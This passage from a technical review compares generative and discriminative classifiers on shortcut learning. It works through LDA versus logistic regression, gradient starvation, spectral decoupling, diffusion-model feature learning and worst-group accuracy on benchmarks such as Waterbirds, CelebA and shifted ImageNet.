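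LDA models the core feature correctly. The class means differ by 2 and the variance is σ², so a typical value of 1 adds 2/σ² to the log-odds, or 88.9 at σ = 0.15. LDA's mistake is to add 4.44 for the shortcut instead of the correct 2.20, but both are negligible next to 88.9. At σ = 0.6, the core feature adds only 5.56, so the mistake matters.

For a minority example with y = +1, the spurious feature is −B. LDA gets it right only if 5.56 times the core reading exceeds 4.44, so the reading must be above 0.8. Readings have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so this happens 63% of the time. The exact classifier needs 5.56 times the reading to exceed only 2.20, which means a reading above 0.40. That happens 84% of the time. The same steps at other values of σ give:

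| σ of the core feature | Log-odds from a typical core reading | Minority accuracy, LDA | Minority accuracy, exact classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 88.9 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.30 | 22.2 | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 0.45 | 9.9 | 88.9% | 95.8% |
| 0.60 | 5.6 | 63.1% | 84.3% |

Logistic regression can represent the exact classifier because the correct log-odds are a weighted sum of the two features. With enough data it would reach 84%, while LDA would stay at 63%. At σ = 0.6, on test data with the same mix as the training data, LDA gets 96.2% and the exact classifier gets 97.5%, so an ordinary test would hardly show the difference.

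At σ = 0.6, the exact classifier also gives the core feature less weight and the spurious feature more. A rule using only the core feature would get 95.2% accuracy on every group. As in the CelebA example, the preference for consistent features is not unique to generative classifiers. In this example, LDA had an advantage only while logistic regression had too little data, and only because the core feature was so reliable that LDA's mistake about the shortcut didn't matter.

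### Where each method wins

Li and colleagues also mapped which method performs better under a range of conditions, and they call the result a generalization phase diagram. They fixed the number of examples at 32 and the number of features at 1,024, then varied the scale B of the spurious feature and the variance of the noise features for each of three values of σ. In the table, "shifted" means accuracy on the minority group.

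| Conditions | Better on ordinary test data | Better on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| High noise variance | LDA | LDA |
| Low noise variance | Logistic regression | Logistic regression |
| Moderate noise variance with a strong spurious feature | Logistic regression | LDA |

The remaining combination, in which LDA did better on ordinary data but worse after the shift, was extremely rare. As σ rose, LDA relied more on the spurious and noise features.

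The effect of noise variance on logistic regression fits the maximum-margin account. If the standard deviation of the noise were 0.01, the noise part of an example would have a length of only 0.32, and memorising that example would take a weight vector of length 3, which is longer than the one needed to use the core feature.

The noise affects LDA differently. In an idealised LDA, the variances are given, the features are correctly assumed to be independent, and only the means have to be estimated. With m examples per class, each noise feature then adds a random error with a variance of about 2/m to the log-odds, regardless of its scale. With 1,024 noise features and 16 examples per class, the standard deviation of the total error is √(1024 × 2/16) ≈ 11. This is small next to the 88.9 that the core feature contributes at σ = 0.15, but twice the 5.56 it contributes at σ = 0.6. So the core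 feature can outweigh the errors from a thousand noise features only if it is reliable enough. The LDA in the experiment also had to estimate the covariance, so this calculation shows the direction of the effect, not the exact boundaries in the diagram.

Li and colleagues place two of their real datasets, Waterbirds and the satellite images of FMoW, in the region of the diagram where LDA does better on both measures. They place CelebA and the comment dataset CivilComments where LDA does better only after the shift, and the tissue slides of Camelyon17 on the border between the two regions. They based these placements on how the real classifiers performed, not on measurements of B or noise variance in the photographs, which they acknowledge would be hard to obtain. The diagram therefore summarizes those results but does not predict them.

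### A matched test with the opposite result

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, object to the choice of LDA and logistic regression. LDA computes its weights from a formula, which gives it an advantage when the data fit its assumptions, while logistic regression has to search for its weights step by step. Comparing them can therefore confuse the effect of the training objective with that of the estimation method. The general point is fair, but the spurious feature in Li and colleagues' data did not fit LDA's assumptions, and this misfit hurt LDA at σ = 0.6. Logistic regression also finds a solution on those data without trouble, but that solution relies on noise.

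Kasa and colleagues trained both kinds of model by gradient descent. The discriminative model was a network with two hidden layers and 17,410 parameters. The generative model was a MADE (masked autoencoder for distribution estimation) with 18,440 parameters. It predicts each feature in turn as a single Gaussian, computing the mean and variance from the earlier features and the class. Both used the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size and stopping rule, and neither was initialised from a formula.

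The data were generated as before, with a spurious feature that matched the class label 90% of the time. This feature now had a small spread, so its distribution within each class had two peaks, a tall one on the usual side and a short one on the other. The main configuration had two noise features, and further runs had up to 64.

The generative model did worse:

- The discriminative network learned a nearly straight boundary that followed the core feature. The generative model learned curved contours that favoured the majority group.
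- With more noise features, the generative model's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the discriminative network lost little.
- The discriminative network had higher overall and worst-group accuracy for small, medium and large training sets.
- When the core feature became more informative relative to the spurious one, the discriminative network improved and the generative model hardly changed.

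Kasa and colleagues repeated the test with two transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. The discriminative one looked at all the features at once before predicting the label, and the generative one predicted each feature from those before it, again with Gaussian distributions. The discriminative transformer again had higher worst-group accuracy. A shortage of parameters is unlikely to explain the generative model's lower accuracy, because the two models were close in size in the main test and the generative one was larger in the runs with 64 noise features (42,372 parameters against 25,346). Kasa and colleagues claim only that modelling the inputs does not by itself protect against shortcuts, not that every generative classifier is worse.

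### Why the two tests disagree

The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Li and colleagues | Kasa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generative model | LDA | MADE, or a transformer |
| How it is fitted | Formula | Gradient descent |
| Number of features | 1,026 in the main test | 4 to 66 |
| Spurious feature within a class | Two exact values | Two Gaussian peaks |
| Shifted test | Minority group | Spurious feature removed |

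A difference in the number of features could be enough to change which classifier wins. In Li and colleagues' main test, logistic regression failed because it could use a thousand noise features to memorise the examples, which it could not have done with only two. By the logic of the phase diagram, a discriminative classifier should win when there is little noise to overfit, and Kasa and colleagues' main test is close to that case.

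The seemingly contradictory findings on noise can both be right because the experiments changed different things. Li and colleagues increased the variance of the noise, which makes memorising easier for logistic regression. Kasa and colleagues increased the number of noise features, which gives a generative model more to estimate. The second effect is surprisingly large, though. For the idealised classifier described above, 64 noise features and 1,000 examples per class would add an error with a standard deviation of only 0.36 to the log-odds, which is far too little to reduce accuracy to chance. The poor results probably reflect MADE's poor fit to the distribution more than a general weakness of generative classifiers.

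The shape of the spurious feature is a likely reason for the poor fit. Like LDA, MADE has to describe two peaks with one Gaussian, which causes the same problem. Suppose the peaks are at −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. For a reading of 1, the single Gaussian gives log-odds of 2.62 when the correct value is 2.19. For a reading of 1.5, it gives 3.93, although the correct log-odds never exceed 2.20 because the spurious feature is wrong one time in ten however extreme the reading is. More data would not correct this error, which fits the finding that larger training sets did not fully remove the generative model's reliance on the shortcut. The transformer results do not rule out this explanation, because the generative transformer also used Gaussian distributions. Models that predict tokens, such as language models, give each possible token its own probability and do not have this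 restriction.

A single Gaussian does not fully explain the results. With peaks like these, the model should do better when the core feature becomes more reliable, as LDA did at σ = 0.15, but MADE hardly changed. Training by gradient descent may have left the density poorly fitted. The matched procedure also stopped both models according to validation accuracy. This criterion suits the discriminative network but is only indirect for a model of the inputs, so the two models may not have been equally well trained despite sharing a procedure.

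Li and colleagues tested on examples where the spurious feature is wrong, but it is unclear how Kasa and colleagues shifted their data. They describe the spurious feature as "removed", which could mean that they set it to zero or gave it a random sign. If it is zero, a symmetric Gaussian model gets no evidence from it and should fall back on the core feature, so a failure would point to a badly fitted density rather than reliance on the shortcut. If its sign is random, the feature would indicate the wrong class in half of the test examples, and a model that overstates the spurious evidence would lose accuracy.

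A small change to the experiment by Kasa and colleagues could separate these explanations. Giving MADE a mixture of two Gaussians for each feature instead of one would let it represent the true distribution. If it still did worse than the discriminative network with plenty of data, the problem would be in training. If it did as well, the original result would be a case of misspecification, like LDA at σ = 0.6.

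## Whether modelling every feature keeps the training signal alive

Li and colleagues attribute their results mainly to a difference in training signal. They argue that a discriminative classifier's signal fades once a shortcut fits most of the training labels, while a generative classifier's signal continues.

### How a shortcut removes the signal

Take a logistic regression with a core feature x_c, a spurious feature x_s and a label y of −1 or +1:

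s = w_c · x_c + w_s · x_s
p(y|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−y · s))

Gradient descent on the loss −log p(y|x) changes the core weight, for each example, in proportion to

(1 − p(y|x)) · y · x_c

The update for the spurious weight is the same, with x_s in place of x_c. The factor 1 − p(y|x) is 0.5 when both weights are zero and falls to 0.01 once the model gives the right label a probability of 99%, no matter which feature produced that confidence.

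Suppose both features always agree with the label in training, but the spurious one is ten times as large: x_c = y and x_s = 10y. Starting from zero, w_s grows ten times as fast as w_c, so the spurious feature's contribution to the score, 10 · w_s, is always 100 times the core feature's. When the probability of the right label reaches 99%, the score is 4.6, and the core feature contributes only 0.05 of it. Without the spurious feature, the core feature would have to contribute all 4.6. If the spurious feature then has the wrong sign, the model gives the right label a probability of about 1%.

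A shortcut that is right only 90% of the time is less damaging. If a classifier has learned only this shortcut, with the correct confidence, the factor is 0.1 on the majority examples and 0.9 on the exceptions. The average signal for the core weight is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, down from 0.5, and half of it comes from the exceptions. The core weight therefore keeps growing, unless the model fits the exceptions another way, such as by memorising them.

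Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, where they studied how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, in a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights.

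They also show the effect in a small network with 500 hidden units and two-dimensional data. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both dimensions. After a slight shift in the data allowed a straight line to separate them, it learned that line and ignored the vertical dimension. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser didn't change this.

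### Margins and slow convergence

Besides starvation, in which the training signal fades, a second account concerns the solution that training approaches. On separable data, as on Li and colleagues' artificial data, gradient descent moves towards the maximum-margin solution, which fits every example with the smallest possible weights.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why a classifier would rely on a shortcut when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. In the simplest case, with one core feature and one two-valued spurious feature, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature, but training approaches that classifier extremely slowly. The training equations can be solved exactly when both features have size 1, the shortcut is right 90% of the time, and the loss is exponential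 (a close relative of the logistic loss). The spurious weight then levels off at 1.10, while the core weight grows like ln(0.6t), where t is the number of steps times the step size. The spurious weight is 17% of the core weight at t = 1,000 and still 8% at t = 1,000,000.

A classifier like this gets even the exceptions right and fails only if the spurious feature becomes several times larger than it was in training. Nagarajan and colleagues tested the effect on neural networks by copying the majority images until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Copying images does not change the maximum-margin solution, yet the networks became more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature.

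With many core dimensions, the maximum-margin solution itself uses the shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm of the weights needed to fit digits or photographs grows with the number of training examples, probably because larger samples contain more awkward cases. A classifier can then keep its weights smaller by fitting the majority with the shortcut and using the core features only for the exceptions.

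Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that a linear classifier can fail this way even with fewer weights than examples. They trained on 1,000 examples with 300 features. One feature gave the label exactly, a spurious feature ten times as large matched the label 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the classifier fitted every training example but scored below 40% on test data where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. It had used the noise features to fit the training examples that the spurious feature got wrong. The failure comes from learning, because an exact classifier would ignore the spurious feature.

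Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a remedy called spectral decoupling, which adds a penalty on large scores to the loss:

loss = −log p(y|x) + (λ/2) · s²

Puli and colleagues point out that an assumption behind Pezeshki and colleagues' theory fails in their linear example, although the penalty still works there. Their own explanation is that the penalty gives every example the same ideal score in favour of its label. A perfect core feature can give all examples that score, but a shortcut gives the majority higher scores than the exceptions. They compared ordinary training with spectral decoupling on three benchmarks, choosing settings with or without group labels in the validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over two runs:

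| Training | Group labels for choosing settings | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | Yes | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Ordinary | No | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

Ordinary training was also sensitive to its settings. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and weight decay shifted its worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. Li and colleagues tuned both settings for their discriminative classifiers but did not include spectral decoupling among their baselines. If fading gradients cause the gap between generative and discriminative classifiers, spectral decoupling should close much of it with little extra computation. Testing this would require comparing it directly with generative classifiers.

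### What the generative loss changes

By the chain rule, the generative loss for the same two features is a sum:

−log p(x_c, x_s | y) = −log p(x_s | y) − log p(x_c | x_s, y)

Learning the shortcut lowers only the first term. The second term remains until the model has learned how the core feature behaves, and the term's gradient contains no factor of 1 − p(y|x). A generative model therefore still gets a training signal from the core feature after it has learned the shortcut.

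The argument is weaker than it looks, because modelling the core feature is different from linking it to the label. A face model that ignores the label still has to learn what blond hair looks like. Suppose that a model has already learned the shortcut, and let H be the entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify something. The most that each loss can still fall by linking the core feature to the label is

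Discriminative: H(y | x_s) − H(y | x_s, x_c)
Generative: H(x_c | x_s) − H(x_c | x_s, y)

Once a model has learned the shortcut, learning how the core feature relates to the label reduces the expected loss by the same amount in generative and discriminative training. The amounts are equal because both are the mutual information between the label and the core feature, conditional on the shortcut, and mutual information is symmetric. With a perfect core feature and a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, the reduction is 0.47 bits per example. Modelling every feature therefore does not strengthen the training signal for learning this relationship.

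A discriminative classifier can remove those bits without learning the link by memorising the labels of the exceptions, which takes at most one bit for each. Its training loss then provides no further signal. A generative model would have to predict each training example's hair colour another way, for instance by memorising the photograph. That is a much larger task, so the generative loss should preserve the signal best when a discriminative network can easily memorise.

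This also fits Kasa and colleagues' main test, where the discriminative network had little chance to memorise the exceptions, so those examples kept providing a training signal for the core feature.

### Gradient norms on CivilComments

Li and colleagues tested their account on CivilComments, where the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic. Their minority group was toxic comments about Black people. For each training comment, they computed the length of the loss gradient over all the model's parameters, then averaged the lengths within the majority and the minority. The discriminative and generative models have different architectures and losses, so Li and colleagues divided each model's averages by its majority average at epoch 5.

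In the discriminative model, the majority gradient quickly vanished. The minority gradient started high and eventually decayed too. In the generative model, the two groups' gradients stayed very similar and grew slightly during training.

The discriminative result is good evidence for starvation. The majority examples stopped contributing to the training signal first, and the exceptions stopped once the model had fitted them. This doesn't show which feature the network had used, but the two-feature model predicts this order.

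The generative half is much harder to interpret. Li and colleagues note that the gradient for a single example never reaches zero in a generative model, because some change to the parameters would always make that example more likely. A one-parameter model shows how little this may mean. Let the core feature be Gaussian with mean m · y and standard deviation 0.15, with a true m of 1. The gradient for one example is

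y · (x_c − m · y) / 0.15²

The average size of a single example's gradient is about 44 at m = 0 and 5.3 at m = 1. At m = 1, the gradients of different examples cancel out, so there is nothing left to learn, but their average size stays at 5.3 however long training continues. A measurement like Li and colleagues' would therefore show a healthy signal in a model that had finished learning.

Their measurement averages the lengths of the gradients, so it gives the same result whether the gradients agree or cancel. Most of each gradient also presumably comes from ordinary word prediction, which has little to do with toxicity. The groups may look similar only because their comments are about equally hard to predict word by word.

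Another result from the same paper counts against the broad version of the argument. Li and colleagues trained a model of the same architecture to predict the words first and the label last. This model also models the joint distribution and must account for every word, but its worst-group accuracy was no better than that of a purely discriminative model. Modelling the whole input was therefore not enough, and the label also had to come first so that every word prediction could depend on it.

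### What diffusion training learns

In *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2024) compare generative and discriminative training mathematically. Each of their artificial images has one patch containing a fixed pattern for its class, called the signal, and another containing random noise that differs from image to image and is unrelated to the class. They trained a small two-layer network either to classify the images or to remove added noise, as a diffusion model does, and tracked how closely its weights lined up with the signal and with the noise patches of the training images.

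The outcome depends on the quantity

n · ‖μ‖² / (σ² · d)

where n is the number of images, ‖μ‖ the length of the signal, σ the standard deviation of the noise and d the number of values in a patch. In the diffusion model, the ratio of signal learning to noise learning is proportional to this quantity. The classifier has a sharp transition instead. Above a certain constant it learns almost only the signal, and below a smaller constant almost only the noise.

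Early in training, the classifier's alignment with each pattern grows by a percentage of its current size at every step, while the diffusion model's grows by a roughly fixed amount. If the alignments with signal and noise start equal and grow by 10% and 5% a step, the signal alignment is about 105 times as large as the noise alignment after 100 steps. If they grow by fixed amounts in a ratio of two to one, it ends up only about twice as large.

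Simulations with 30 images and 1,000 values per patch agreed with this. The proof requires far more values per patch, on the order of n⁷ for n images, which is over 20 billion for 30 images. Han and colleagues also placed handwritten zeros and ones next to patches of noise. When they scaled the digits down to a tenth of their brightness, the classifier learned mainly the noise, but the diffusion model reconstructed both. With brighter digits, the classifier learned mainly the digit, and the diffusion model still learned both.

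Han and colleagues connect this to shortcut learning, since a classifier tends to ignore whatever is harder to learn. The connection is plausible, but their data contain no spurious feature. The noise is specific to each image, so learning it means memorising images. When the digits were bright, this made the diffusion model's balanced learning less useful than the classifier's. Their diffusion network also never receives the class label, so the theory covers how it learns patterns but not the link between patterns and classes, which a generative classifier depends on.

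### Learning a feature and giving it the right weight

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model can learn both features without using them equally. A class-conditional model also learns the spurious feature thoroughly, and Kasa and colleagues blame this for the failures of their generative models. In their view, the correlation becomes part of each class's density, so examples that break it get a low likelihood.

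However, a low likelihood does no harm if it is equally low under every class. Kasa and colleagues correctly add that discriminative classifiers can ignore features they don't need, but a classifier whose training signal has died out also ignores features it does need.

A network trained with the spectral decoupling penalty can learn a shortcut and still rely on it less. Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty on the coloured digits of *Invariant Risk Minimization*, where colour predicts the label well in training but is reversed in the test data. An ordinary network got 23.7% on the test set and a network with the penalty got 68.4%. On images that kept the colour but had no digit, both got 9.4%, so both had learned the colour rule. The penalised network was less confident in that rule than the ordinary network, which was completely confident, and this let the digit's shape outweigh the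 colour.

The penalty worked here partly by making the network fit its training data less well. Training accuracy was 70.0%, although colour alone would have given 85%. Pezeshki and colleagues also had access to the test distribution when they chose the settings, and they present the result only as a sign that the penalty gives some control over which features a network learns.

Autoregressive models may have their own form of starvation, which would fit the lower accuracy of Chen and colleagues' larger image models. If the first tokens show grass, they already provide much of the information the label carries about the rest of the picture, so the label helps less when the model predicts the cow.

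### Telling the explanations apart

A gradient that stays large may mean that the model is still learning the core feature, that it has learned the feature but given it too little weight, or that it is memorising training examples. Memorisation is a serious possibility. Kasa and colleagues cite a study by Makroo and colleagues in which generative text classifiers were more vulnerable to membership inference, an attack that detects whether an example was in the training set.

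An experiment could separate them by inserting a word into real comments with a chosen correlation to the label, so that the inserted word's correct weight is known. One transformer architecture would then be trained with the label first, with the label last, and on the label alone. Two measurements at regular checkpoints would do most of the work:

- **Shared gradient:** whether a step that lowers the loss on training exceptions also lowers the label error, computed by Bayes' rule for the generative model, on exceptions it has never seen.
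- **Feature weight:** how much the log-odds change when an editor swaps only the inserted word, or only the words that make the comment toxic.

| Explanation | Shared gradient after the model learns the shortcut | Feature weight |
|---|---|---|
| Still learning the core feature | Clearly positive | Core weight keeps rising |
| Learned but underweighted | Near zero | Core weight levels off too low, or the inserted word's weight stays too high |
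| Memorising | Near zero | Core weight stays flat while likelihood rises on training comments and falls on new ones |

The same experiment should also include a discriminative model trained with spectral decoupling. If that model kept its training signal and matched the generative model on unseen exceptions, gradient starvation would be the right explanation, but modelling the whole input would be a more demanding fix than necessary.

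## Accuracy under spurious correlations and changed image sources

Experiments on real datasets are less controlled than those that insert a word, but they show whether these effects matter for accuracy in practice. Researchers usually train both kinds of classifier on a dataset with a known shortcut or a known change of source, then compare their accuracy after the shift. Li and colleagues did this on five standard benchmarks. Other teams have since tested some of the same datasets and several shifted versions of ImageNet, and their results agree only partly.

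### Five benchmarks without group labels

In Waterbirds, the task is to classify birds as water birds or land birds. The images are cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, and 95% of the training birds have the background that matches their type. CelebA is the hair-colour task described earlier. Camelyon17 is the tumour task on tissue slides, with training slides from three hospitals and test slides from a fourth. In FMoW, the task is to classify what a building or piece of land in a satellite image is used for. Its test images are from later years than its training images, and the score after the shift is the lowest accuracy in any region of the world. CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or not, and mentions of a demographic group are correlated with the label.

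Every classifier in the main comparison started from random weights. For images, the generative classifier was a diffusion model trained with the default settings of an image-generation pipeline. The discriminative classifiers were ResNets of three sizes, each trained with 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Li and colleagues selected models by class-averaged accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They used no group labels and did not tune any model to the shift.

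They trained the discriminative networks in four ways:

- Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training examples.
- Learning from Failure trains one network to rely on shortcuts, then makes a second network concentrate on the examples that the first gets wrong.
- Just Train Twice trains a network, picks out the examples that still have a high loss, and trains a new network on a set with extra copies of them.
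- Class balancing draws equally many examples from each class.

A fifth method, DFR, normally retrains a network on data in which every group is equally common. Without group labels, it only balances the classes, so no method in the comparison balances the groups. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy before the shift, followed by the worst-group accuracy or, for Camelyon17, the accuracy on images from the new hospital.

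| Dataset | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Class balancing | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 / 32.2 | 86.4 / 28.9 | 88.1 / 32.9 | 90.8 / 31.6 | 96.8 / 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 / 50.5 | 90.8 / 34.0 | 91.9 / 42.1 | 94.1 / 68.9 | 91.2 / 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 / 78.3 | 90.5 / 66.3 | 88.1 / 65.8 | 95.2 / 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 / 27.5 | 49.6 / 31.0 | 52.1 / 31.8 | 39.3 / 26.1 | 62.8 / 35.8 |
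| CivilComments | 90.6 / 53.3 | 87.9 / 49.4 | 89.2 / 55.6 | 90.1 / 58.1 | 79.8 / 61.4 |

The generative classifier has the highest accuracy after the shift on all five datasets. Its lead over the best baseline is 46.5 points on Waterbirds, 12.5 on Camelyon17, 4.0 on FMoW, 3.3 on CivilComments and 0.5 on CelebA.

The result on CelebA is a tie, because the half-point difference is about one photograph in the smallest group. Class balancing was also 2.9 points more accurate before the shift, so these numbers probably favor the discriminative network, which needs far less compute to run. On CivilComments, the generative classifier led after the shift, but at a loss of nearly 11 points in average accuracy, and other studies of text have conflicting results on whether there is a lead at all.

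On FMoW, the diffusion model lost 27.0 points between the two tests, more than ordinary training (23.6) or Just Train Twice (20.3). It still had higher accuracy than both on the second test because it started so much higher. This is a real advantage in learning the task, but it doesn't show that the model relies less on features that change from year to year.

Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training on CelebA and Camelyon17, although they are designed to prevent shortcuts. The protocol is a likely reason. Just Train Twice was originally tuned using group labels in the validation data, and without them, tuning doesn't favour settings that work well on rare groups. Li and colleagues' protocol, which doesn't use such labels, is realistic because people often don't know which shortcut to look for. But it puts methods that need tuning at a greater disadvantage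 than a diffusion model that works with its default settings.

### Where effective robustness appears

Li and colleagues also plotted every model's accuracy after the shift against its accuracy before it to check for effective robustness. On CelebA and CivilComments, the generative classifiers lay above the discriminative trend line. The same may be true on Camelyon17, but the results were noisy. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers lay on the discriminative trend line, but further up.

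So the largest gain in the table, on Waterbirds, does not count as effective robustness. By this measure, a ResNet with 96.8% accuracy before the shift should also do far better on the worst group. However, no discriminative method in the table exceeded 90.8%, so it is unknown whether the line continues that far. On CelebA, the generative classifier has effective robustness, but its worst-group accuracy is no better than that of the best baseline.

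Each discriminative point in the plots comes from a separate training run, whereas the diffusion points are checkpoints of a single run. Successive checkpoints resemble one another, so a row of them above the line is weaker evidence than the same number of independent models would be.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern on two further datasets from the BREEDS collection. Living-17 has 17 classes of animals and Entity-30 has 30 broader classes. Each class combines narrower ImageNet categories, and the test images come from categories that were absent in training, so a model might learn "dog" from some breeds and have to recognise others. The diffusion classifiers showed effective robustness on both datasets, and the effect was much stronger on Entity-30. The discriminative results came from the original BREEDS paper, which had tried several architectures, stronger augmentation and adversarial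 training. The comparison therefore covers a variety of discriminative models, but the training conditions were not matched.

### Model size and the image encoder

The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest ResNet had 26 million, so size might explain the diffusion model's robustness. To test this, Li and colleagues compared ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. Larger networks did no better on Waterbirds and Camelyon17. On FMoW, ResNet-101 did better than ResNet-50, but ResNet-152 did no better than ResNet-101. Li and colleagues say they can "confidently conclude" that size does not explain the robustness.

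For images, the ResNet sweep does not fully rule out model size as the explanation, because even ResNet-152 has only about 60 million parameters, less than a sixth of the diffusion model's number. It does show that adding capacity to a ResNet is not an easy way to get the same result. The evidence is better for text, where the generative model had higher worst-group accuracy with fewer parameters than the discriminative model (42 million against 67 million).

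Larger generative classifiers were not always better either. They did much better on FMoW and CivilComments, both before and after the shift. But on Camelyon17, a model 5.5 times as large was clearly worse on images from the new hospital, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

The pretrained image encoder is another possible confound. Replacing it with principal component analysis raised accuracy on Camelyon17 but cut worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 61.7%, so the encoder may account for up to 18 points of the generative classifier's lead on that dataset. But 61.7% is still nearly twice the best discriminative result, 32.9%, so most of the lead remains even with no pretrained parts in the generative classifier.

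### What pretrained networks reach

Training from scratch gives a cleaner comparison of the two objectives, but most people classifying photographs would start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues made one such comparison by fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 on CelebA. Pretraining helped, but it closed little of the gap in effective robustness, even though the network had been trained on 1.2 million additional labelled photographs.

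Puli and colleagues' tests of spectral decoupling, the penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed, allow a wider comparison because the networks were already pretrained. All the figures are worst-group accuracies:

| Classifier | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, from scratch | None | 79.4% | 69.4% |
| Best discriminative method, from scratch | None | 32.9% | 68.9% |
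| Pretrained network, ordinary training | None | 69.1% | 57.5% |
| Pretrained network, spectral decoupling | None | 78.7% | 70.3% |
| Pretrained network, spectral decoupling | To choose settings | 80.5% | 81.4% |

Pretraining raises the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on Waterbirds from 32.2% to 69.1%. This is expected, since ImageNet contains dozens of bird species and a network that already recognises birds can rely less on the background. With a simple penalty added, the discriminative network matches the diffusion model on both datasets. With group labels for every training photograph, Sagawa and colleagues reached 86.7% on CelebA, far above either model. The two teams differed in more than pretraining, so small gaps in the table are uninformative.

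On these two datasets, a generative classifier trained from scratch is no more accurate than a good pretrained network. This is only weak evidence about the training objectives themselves, because neither team gave the generative classifier comparable pretraining. A pretrained diffusion model fine-tuned on Waterbirds might do better still.

### Three of the datasets again, with transformers

*Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* provides the most informative check on the benchmark results. Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk trained transformers of two sizes from scratch on Camelyon17, CelebA and FMoW, and selected models as Li and colleagues did. They used transformers of similar size for the generative and discriminative objectives, which removes much of the doubt about parameter counts. The discriminative figures are averages over three runs.

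The σ-stitching baseline, new in this section, uses a loss proposed by Puli and colleagues. This loss rises again when an example's score gets too large, so a network can't keep lowering it by becoming more confident in a shortcut. In the table, the first number is for the base size and the second for the large size, both after the shift.

| Method | Camelyon17, new hospital | CelebA, worst group | FMoW, worst group |
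|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1 / 53.8 | 34.2 / 35.9 | 13.7 / 14.0 |
| Class balancing | 57.8 / 54.3 | 42.6 / 45.3 | 13.9 / 13.0 |
| σ-stitching | 66.7 / 67.7 | 46.1 / 41.9 | not reported |
| DiT (diffusion) | 58.6 / 52.5 | 60.1 / 59.6 | 28.1 / 27.4 |
| RandAR, fixed token order | 64.7 / 50.1 | 57.2 / 59.4 | 20.5 / 18.9 |
| RandAR, random token orders | 78.3 / 76.3 | 60.0 / 63.9 | 27.6 / 27.3 |

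On CelebA and FMoW, the original result holds in direction, and the leads are much larger than before. On Camelyon17, the diffusion classifier correctly classified about 99% of slides from familiar hospitals, compared with about 95% for ordinary training, but its accuracy on the new hospital fell to the same level as ordinary training's. Only the autoregressive model with random orders did clearly better than σ-stitching.

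The two studies disagree about which dataset favors generative classifiers. Li and colleagues, using convolutional networks and a diffusion model built largely from convolutions, found a tie on CelebA and a generative lead of 12.5 points on Camelyon17. Sudakov and colleagues, using transformers, found a generative lead of about 15 points on CelebA and no lead for diffusion on Camelyon17.

Much of this gap arises because discriminative transformers trained from scratch on these datasets classify poorly. With ordinary training, the base transformer got 34.2% on CelebA's worst group, while a ResNet got 50.5%. A class-balanced ResNet on CelebA (68.9%) and a ResNet trained with Just Train Twice on FMoW (31.8%) each beat every model in the table above, including the generative ones. Such comparisons across studies are loose, but differences this large suggest that the architecture matters about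 as much as the choice between p(x|y) and p(y|x).

The σ-stitching results are also evidence about gradient starvation, since this loss counteracts the same tendency as spectral decoupling. On CelebA, it closed 12 of the 26 points between ordinary training and the diffusion classifier at the base size, and 6 of 24 at the large size. Runaway confidence in the shortcut therefore explains part of the gap but probably not all of it, although σ-stitching was tuned without group labels and may not show its full effect. On Camelyon17, σ-stitching did better than the diffusion classifier at both sizes, by 8 and 15 points.

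Waterbirds was not among the datasets. The largest lead in the original comparison therefore still rests on the experiments of Li and colleagues alone.

### Shifted versions of ImageNet

Several test sets contain ImageNet classes in unfamiliar forms. ImageNet-R has paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 classes, and ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white drawings. ImageNet-C applies artificial corruptions to ordinary photographs. ImageNet-A contains only natural photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

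Sudakov and colleagues also scored the ImageNet-1K classifiers compared earlier on these sets. These are the results for the large models, with the corruptions at strength 3 out of 5:

| Classifier | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R | Gaussian noise | JPEG compression | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (discriminative) | 80.3% | 40.9% | 62.0% | 69.4% | 16.6% |
| DINOv2 (discriminative) | 81.9% | 47.6% | 49.7% | 73.6% | 36.3% |
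| DiT (diffusion) | 77.1% | 39.3% | 46.7% | 64.2% | 13.3% |
| LlamaGen (autoregressive) | 64.0% | 29.8% | 35.8% | 45.2% | 14.3% |
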